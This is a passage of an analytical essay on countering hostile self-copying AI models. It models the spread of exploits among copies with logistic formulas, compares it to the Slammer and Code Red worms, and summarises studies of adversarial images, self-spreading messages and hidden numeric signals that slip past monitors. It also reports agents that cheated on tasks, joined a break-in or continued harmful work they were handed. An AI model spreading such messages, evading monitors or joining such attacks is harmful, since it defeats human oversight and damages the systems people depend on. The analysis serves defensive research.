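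The advantage shrinks as the live copies change, and how quickly depends on the kind of change. A new filter doesn't alter the weights, so an exploit would still work if people could get it past the filter. Switching to an unrelated model could immediately make most private results useless. Retraining has an intermediate effect because some exploits carry over to a new version, as the public jailbreak of DeepSeek's models did.

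A retrained model that passes its own tests may still be vulnerable to attacks developed on an older model. FAR.AI describes a 2017 study in which Papernot and colleagues examined image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. The usual attacks failed when applied directly to these networks, because training had hidden the signals that the attacks follow, but examples built against a different network still fooled them. People holding old weights might therefore find exploits that the copies' own tests had missed.

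Humans would probably still need some live practice. A Go player on FAR.AI's team adapted the attack on KataGo for use against Leela Zero, and after a few games could beat it frequently. But Leela Zero didn't learn from its losses, and hostile copies might fix the flaw after the first failed attempt.

People could need fewer live attempts if they imitated the copies' repairs first. They could retrain their private copy in twenty plausible ways and keep only the exploits that worked on all twenty versions. Those exploits would be more likely to work on the version they actually faced, provided the copies had changed themselves in a similar way.

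People could also capture the new version. In the self-copying experiment, every successful copy left a complete set of weights on the machine it had taken over. If hostile copies spread this way and sent each retrained version to all their machines, people could regain white-box access to the current model by seizing just one machine before the copies erased or encrypted its files.

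## A worked example: an attack spreading while a fix is installed

Copies that control their own servers can install any repair they devise, but an exploit may spread from copy to copy while they work. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many copies the exploit will reach before the repair takes effect.

### The race as a formula

Suppose people get an exploit into one copy, and every affected copy passes it on in its messages to others. At first nearly all of these messages reach unaffected copies, so the number affected doubles at regular intervals. Later, more and more messages go to copies that already have the exploit, and the spread slows down. Mathematicians call this logistic growth:

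x(t) = 1 / (1 + (N/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

- x(t) is the share of copies affected at time t.
- t is the time since the attack began.
- N is the total number of copies.
- a is the number affected at the start.
- d is the doubling time at the start, before the attack begins to run out of targets.

This example assumes that an attack starts with one of a million copies, that the number affected initially doubles every ten minutes, and that the fix takes effect on every copy at the same moment and stops all further spread. If the fix takes effect after two hours, the attack has had 12 doubling periods. Since 2^12 is 4,096, the share affected is 1 / (1 + 999,999/4,096), or about 0.4 percent. If the fix takes effect after four hours, or 24 doubling periods, the share is about 94 percent. About 940,000 more copies are affected in those two extra hours.

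Rearranging the formula gives the time T that the attack needs to reach a share s:

T = d × log₂[(N/a − 1) × s/(1 − s)]

In the example, the attack reaches 10 percent of the copies after 2 hours 48 minutes, half after 3 hours 19 minutes, 90 percent after 3 hours 51 minutes and 99.9 percent after just under five hours. It gets to the share s before the fix does if

T < time to detect the attack + time to devise a fix + time to install it

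Nobody knows the share s at which the attack becomes decisive. Losing half the copies might be enough if they depended on one another for most tasks, but even losing 99.9 percent might not be if each could keep working alone.

Detection can use up much of the available time. If the copies notice the attack when it has affected 100 of them, 66 minutes have passed, and they have 54 minutes to devise and install a fix that holds the damage to 0.4 percent. An attack that misleads copies without crashing them might go unnoticed until it had affected 10,000. By then 2 hours 13 minutes would have passed, and the attack would reach half of the copies in another 66 minutes.

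### Faster attacks and slower fixes

The table gives the share of a million copies affected when the fix takes effect, again starting from one.

| Doubling time | Fix after 1 hour | Fix after 2 hours | Fix after 4 hours | Fix after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.006% | 0.4% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 20 minutes | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.4% | 94% |
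| 40 minutes | 0.0003% | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.4% |

The outcome depends only on how many times the attack doubles before the fix, so halving the response time helps the copies as much as halving the attack's speed. Most combinations of response time and doubling time leave either almost no copies affected or almost all of them. With a ten-minute doubling time, the affected share climbs from 10 to 90 percent in 63 minutes, so a one-hour error in the estimated response time can reverse the predicted result.

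The size of the population matters much less. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies instead of one million, the attack would reach half of them only 82 minutes later. The number of copies affected at the start matters more because people can choose it. Starting with 1,000 copies instead of one would save them about 100 minutes. In a population of one million, 80 percent of the copies would then be affected after two hours, when the fix arrived, instead of 0.4 percent.

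A real fix wouldn't reach every copy at the same time. Suppose the copies have a fix ready after two hours and install it in random order, at a steady pace, over the next two. Suppose also that it cures affected copies and protects the rest, so patched copies can't spread the attack. The attack then affects about 10 percent of the copies in total, and never more than 5 percent at any one time. If the copies had instead spent the second two hours testing the fix and then installed it everywhere at once, the attack would have reached 94 percent of them first. During a fast attack, the copies would therefore do better to start installing the fix before they finish testing it, despite the risk of a bad update.

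### Slammer and Code Red

The ten-minute doubling time is an assumption, and real computer worms have spread both much faster and much slower. Slammer, which spread among machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At that rate, an attack would reach half of a million copies in under three minutes.

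*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) compares Slammer with an earlier worm, Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, but whose infections took 37 minutes to double. At that slower rate, the attack in the example above would affect about 90 copies in the four hours before a fix.

Both worms tried internet addresses at random. Slammer was faster because it fit in a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. An attack on AI copies would probably spread more like Code Red, since a copy has to read one message and write another before the attack can move on.

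Slammer's growth closely matched the logistic model for only about the first 40 seconds, according to Paxson and Moore's slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. After about three minutes, the worm's traffic had used up the bandwidth it needed to spread. An exploit that made AI copies flood one another with messages could slow its own spread in the same way.

Microsoft had released a patch the summer before Slammer spread, but CU Times' *Fifteen Minutes of Infamy* (2003) noted that many places hadn't installed it. If installing a patch takes 43 days, the recent median among organisations, an attack can reach 90 percent of a million machines before then even if the number infected doubles only every 45 hours.

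Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which reduced congestion but came too late to limit the spread. Moore and colleagues point out that Slammer was an ideal case for a filter because it was easy to recognize and used a channel that carried little else of importance. Blocking a worm that used the same channel as ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Hostile copies would face this harder problem if an attack travelled in the messages they used to coordinate.

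The researchers concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. IT World Canada quoted a warning from Stuart Staniford, one of the team, and his co-authors that "flash worms" could infect every vulnerable machine within tens of seconds. A halt as fast as OpenAI's 35 seconds would limit even an attack that doubled as quickly as Slammer to about 17 copies, but only if something triggered the halt immediately.

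### Inputs that spread between AI agents

The doctored image mentioned earlier spread through the AI models themselves, whereas worms exploit ordinary software. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used simulated agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its memory and asked the other about it. The researchers altered an image so that agents would tend to choose it and give a harmful response, and so that the image would be stored in the other agent's memory. In the largest run, almost all of a million agents were giving the harmful response after 27 to 31 rounds.

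To save computing power, the researchers had started that run with the image in 1,024 agents' memories. By their formula, starting with one agent would have added about 14 rounds, and so would increasing the total from a million agents to a billion.

Their equation also allows agents to recover:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents carrying the image and t counts rounds. β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. The equation divides by two because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise the share carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8, 75 percent of the agents would end up carrying the image if γ were 0.1, and none would if γ were 0.4.

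Copies could therefore stop a spreading attack without repairing the flaw. In the worked example, the attack would lose copies at least as fast as it gained them if they restarted each affected copy with a clean memory within about 14 minutes on average. The simulations support the general idea. In one test with 256 agents that could each remember ten images, 89 percent were giving the harmful response in the 16th round. When they could remember only two, so that new images soon pushed out the altered one, 56 percent were.

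Mixing models gave no protection in another run, where half of the agents used a different model, InstructBLIP. The attack still reached almost all agents of both kinds. But Gu and colleagues had built the attack image using both models, so the result is weak evidence about whether switching to a model the attackers can't study would protect the copies.

Attacks can also spread through text. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) traces this line of research back at least to 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied instructions hidden in text that get each agent to pass them to the next. But when Gu and colleagues tested a written prompt that openly tried to persuade agents to spread harmful content, it infected none of them.

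### Persuasive messages and a one-paragraph defence

By 2026 agents could keep notes between sessions and run commands, which gave an attack more places to persist. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write and repeatedly improve messages meant to persuade agents to adopt a goal and pass it on. They tested these messages in a team of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs. In the chains, each agent lost its conversation between meetings, so the message survived only if the agent had saved it to a file.

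Messages that asked for a specific action, such as running an unknown program, spread much more often when the agent saved them in a file that became part of its standing instructions. Most affected agents did this, and they passed the message on in 55 percent of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17 percent, mostly because they didn't bring it up in the others.

If an affected copy has probability p of passing the message on at each meeting, the number affected tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others. Two meetings are enough when p is 55 percent, while 17 percent requires six. The doubling time depends on both p and how often copies meet. If p is 50 percent, the ten-minute doubling time assumed earlier requires each affected copy to meet a new one about every seven minutes.

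Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions warning them about ideas that try to spread themselves. This made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages to get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the affected one to delete the message. If a warning cut p from 50 to 5 percent, a ten-minute doubling time would become 100 minutes, and after four hours the attack would have reached about five copies. Copies could add such a paragraph in seconds, or have it from the start.

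Other obstacles were less deliberate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Beliefs tended to change as each agent retold them, so a message could keep spreading after losing the content its author cared about. Messages developed in the same way failed to spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention.

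These results suggest that persuasion works poorly against capable copies. But people with a hostile model's weights could search for inputs like Gu's image, which don't depend on persuasion, and a written warning might not stop those. The researchers avoided advanced jailbreaking methods and note that such methods might succeed where theirs failed.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents the record of another agent's harmful task, already under way, and told them to continue. Across four set-ups, agents took the harmful action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent during normal work. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same action directly. The researchers tested only one handover at a time, so the results don't show that such an attack would keep spreading.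 They do suggest that people trying to divert agents might do better to disguise the diversion as another agent's unfinished work than to send it as an order.

Something like a real outbreak happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests after finding one another on an unauthorized message board. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood, which counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because others were doing it. But Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. If so, many of the 700 may have needed little persuading, and the count overstates how easily such behaviour spreads to agents that are doing their job.

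### Signals with nothing to filter

Filters and warnings work best when a message reveals its purpose. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, spread a preference without mentioning it. For each animal, they searched all three-digit numbers for those that made the small model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name that animal as its favourite. They told one agent to love such a number and share this enthusiasm. Each agent then talked only to the next, in a chain of six.

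The researchers discarded the rare conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite. The sixth agent named the lion 6.3 times as often after a conversation about the most effective number as after conversations about random ones. On average, the ten numbers chosen for the lion made that answer 2.1 times as likely. The effect at the end of the chain was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals. In a test with three agents, the choice of number changed the agents' accuracy on factual questions by at most 1.8 percentage points.

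Different numbers work on different models. This suits an attack on identical copies, because a signal that affects one should affect the others. A monitor searching for suspicious content would find only a harmless-looking conversation about a number. But the signal weakens with each retelling, so the thousandth affected copy is less contagious than the first, whereas the logistic formula treats them as equally contagious. People using such a signal would do better to send it directly to as many copies as possible than to rely on the copies to pass it on.

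### An attack on every copy at once

Copies often share more than their weights. They might all read the same popular website, work on the same codebase or receive the same software update. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could trigger the same failure in all of them, even if the copies don't infect one another. An attacker could cause this deliberately, for example by placing an exploit where every copy would read it at the same hour.

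The doubling time then doesn't matter. The share of copies affected is the share the exploit reaches multiplied by the share of those on which it works. If it reaches 95 percent of copies and works on 90 percent of those, it affects 85.5 percent of all copies almost immediately. A faster fix can't reduce that share, but it shortens the time the copies are out of action.

Recovery can spread exponentially, as an attack can. Suppose an exploit disables 99 percent of a million copies, leaving 10,000. If each healthy copy can restore one other every ten minutes, and restored copies help with the rest, the healthy population doubles every ten minutes and all the copies are restored in about 70 minutes. If the exploit disables 99.9 percent, recovery takes about 100 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in survivors gives people only about 33 more minutes, unless no copy survives to start the recovery.

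The survivors would first have to remove the exploit from the shared source, or restored copies would read it and fail again. They would also need permission to restart the other copies. The most valuable targets for people might therefore be the few copies or ordinary programs that can restart the rest.

### What the formula leaves out

Secret preparation happens before the formula starts measuring time, so it affects only the other inputs. People who had practised on a private copy could start with more affected copies, make the exploit more contagious or make it harder to notice. The copies could also prepare by writing a filter in advance, which would cut the time to devise a fix to almost nothing.

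A fix may also work only partly. If, after two hours, the copies install a filter that blocks half of the attempts to pass the exploit on, the doubling time goes from ten minutes to 20. After four hours the attack has reached 21 percent of the copies instead of 94, so even a weak filter can leave time for a better one.

But attackers can change the exploit. If a variant got past the new filter and into 1,000 copies, it would reach half the population in another 100 minutes. The copies would be better prepared this time, since they would already be watching for trouble. Whether they could respond to each variant quickly enough would depend on how similar the variants are, which the formula doesn't account for.

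Copies may go offline to protect themselves. If half of a million copies switch off at the start and messages to them go unanswered, the doubling time again becomes 20 minutes, and after four hours the attack has reached only about 4,000 copies. But half of the population's work stops, which the people behind the attack might count as a success in itself. Copies that came back without the fix would also give the attack new targets. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly say that once a message has infected a large part of a network, most infected agents have to be reset together, or the message spreads again from the rest.

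The formula assumes every copy is equally likely to meet any other, but real copies would work in groups with limited contact between them. When a message could reach the coding agents in *Mind Viruses* only through one go-between, it seldom got past that agent. Cutting the links between groups would help contain an attack, but finding them all may be hard. Wu and colleagues showed that two AI test environments meant to be separate could exchange data over a network they shared by default.

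An attack can also reach a copy without disabling it. In some of Gu and colleagues' failed runs, the image spread widely, but agents carrying it often gave responses that only resembled the harmful one the researchers wanted.

Finally, the formula counts only copies, not harm to the people who depend on them. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. If hospitals and power companies still used loyal copies of a hostile model, an exploit that spread through every copy would disable those too. People could install a fix on the loyal copies before attacking, but any hostile copy that obtained the fix could use it too.
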